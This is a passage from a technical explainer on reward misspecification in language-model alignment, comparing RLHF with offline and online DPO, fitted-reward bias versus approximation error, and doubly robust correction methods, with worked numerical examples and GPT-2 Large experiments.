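If the reward class and the policy class are both wrong, but the reward class is the same as the policy's implicit reward class, RLHF and DPO find the same projection and the same policy. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which method's fitted reward happens to be better. In one construction, RLHF achieves 0.729 and DPO 0.667, but only because the reward class contains a single wrong function that favours a good response. In another, a larger reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO by about 0.000005. This difference proves that the ranking can go either way, but it doesn't suggest that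 the harm is large.

Shi and colleagues also test an online version of DPO, which compares responses drawn from the current policy. It can help because it changes $\mu$. With true rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same features and bound on the policy as before, ordinary DPO achieves a value of about 15.6 and online DPO about 20.3. Ordinary DPO gives the comparison between the second-best and worst responses the same weight as the others, and the class can fit that comparison only by lowering the best response. Online DPO soon stops drawing those two together, so the comparison hardly affects it. But in the example with two equally good responses, online DPO stays at the uniform policy even with a sampler designed for the purpose.

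They checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another network as the true reward and three random seeds. They restricted the reward model by training only its head and last block, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was restricted, and worse when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse when both were restricted, which they attribute to a very weak reward model. In the runs with a good reward model, RLHF used the true reward network itself. Those runs therefore show what happens with a perfect reward, but a reward model fitted to finite data may be imperfect even if its class contains $r^*$.

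Reward models and DPO also differ when data is limited. Suppose only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which a reward model's squared error can shrink like $k\log d/N$, while DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/N$, because the policy also has to learn how the first token affects the value of the second. They cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features can be enough for an effective reward model. With $d=4{,}096$, the reward model's rate is then 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than $d/N$, ignoring constants. But the estimator that achieves this rate is hard to compute. The practical alternative has a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/N}$, which is larger than $d/N$ when $N$ is around $d^2$ or more, the only range where the lower bound for DPO holds.

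### The fit that a policy needs

The best reward to learn under misspecification is the one that leads to the best policy, and maximum likelihood aims at something else. Shi and colleagues work out the difference for a policy class that can express the optimal policy $\pi_r$ for every reward $r$ in $\mathcal R$. Improving the true value of $\pi_r$ is then equivalent to taking gradient steps on

$$\mathbb E_{a,a'\sim\pi_r}\Big[\big((r^*(a)-r^*(a'))-(r(a)-r(a'))\big)^2\Big],$$

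with the distribution $\pi_r$ held fixed at each step. Maximum likelihood instead draws pairs from the dataset and compares preference probabilities, so it largely ignores errors in reward differences that are already large.

In the A, B, C example with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, this objective gives a $\theta$ of about 0.33 for every $w$, whereas the maximum-likelihood fit ranges from −1 to 2. Because the objective contains $r^*$, a developer can only approximate it, by having annotators label pairs from the current policy and drawing more of the pairs for which the logistic curve is flat. Shi and colleagues test a sampler that does this, but they caution that the approximation can be poor when the class is far from $r^*$, which is when a developer would need it most.

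### Bias or approximation error

Approximation error and a coverage coefficient together bound the loss for every true reward within a given distance of the class. The developer can use the bias to determine which reward a particular dataset will produce and which responses that reward overrates.

Working with approximation error requires much less knowledge than finding the bias. A developer choosing a network before collecting data doesn't know $r^*$ and may not know which pairs annotators will see, but may be willing to assume that some function in the class is within 0.1 of $r^*$. Calculating the bias exactly requires $r^*$, which developers training a reward model don't have. The bias is therefore easiest to study in simulations, where the true reward is known. On real data, a developer can still detect parts of it with checks like the earlier one for length.

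Approximation error can't distinguish situations with very different outcomes, which is why it helps to work with the bias. The A, B, C example and its negative have the same class and the same worst-case approximation error of 0.75. In the first, the fitted model loses 1 or 2 depending on the pairs, and in the second it loses 0 or 1. A smaller approximation error also doesn't guarantee a better choice. With $w=0.2$ and a class that contains only $\theta=0.5$, the model picks C and loses 1. If the developer then allows every $\theta$, the approximation error on the data falls, but the model picks A and loses 2.

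The two approaches also suggest different remedies. If the problem is distance, the natural remedy is a larger class. Only a larger class lets the A, B, C model rank B first, and with enough data and suitable pairs it also removes the bias, but it needs more comparisons. If training picks the wrong member of an adequate class, changing the pairs may be easier than enlarging the class. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, balancing the three kinds of comparison is enough to make DPO favour the best response. However, the developer has to know which pairs matter, and these change if the policy changes during training.

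A third option is to keep the class and the pairs and correct the estimate. AuxDPO does this for the policy's implicit reward. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. Doubly robust methods generally start with a model's prediction and add its average error on the data, weighted to match the quantity of interest. In the A, B, C example with 5% A–B pairs, the fitted model predicts that B beats A 30% of the time. In the A–B comparisons, B wins 58 percentage points more often than predicted, and adding this difference gives the correct 88%. The same correction gives B a 73% chance of beating C, so the corrected estimates rank B first even though no reward in the class does.

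This correction is simple only because the same pairs recur. In language, almost every response is new, so the method has to reweight responses by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. A developer who generated the responses can calculate those probabilities, which makes Xu and colleagues' second condition easier to meet than realizability. But the estimate becomes noisy when the ratios are large, so the method works best when the policy stays close to the data.

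Bias and approximation error lead to the same conclusion when $r^*$ is in the class and the data determine it, since both are then zero. They also roughly agree when the class comes close to $r^*$ and the policy's responses resemble the data. If some reward in the class matches every true reward difference to within $\varepsilon$, the earlier bounds on likelihood and reward error combine to give

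$$\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(\Delta\bar r-\Delta r^*)^2\big]}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt\kappa}{2}.$$

With reward differences of up to 4, the typical error of the best-fit reward on the data is therefore at most $3.8\varepsilon$, or 0.19 points of reward for $\varepsilon=0.05$. The bound holds for any mixture of pairs, but only as an average over that mixture. If the policy will rely on a kind of pair that makes up only 1% of the data, the error on those pairs can be up to ten times as large.
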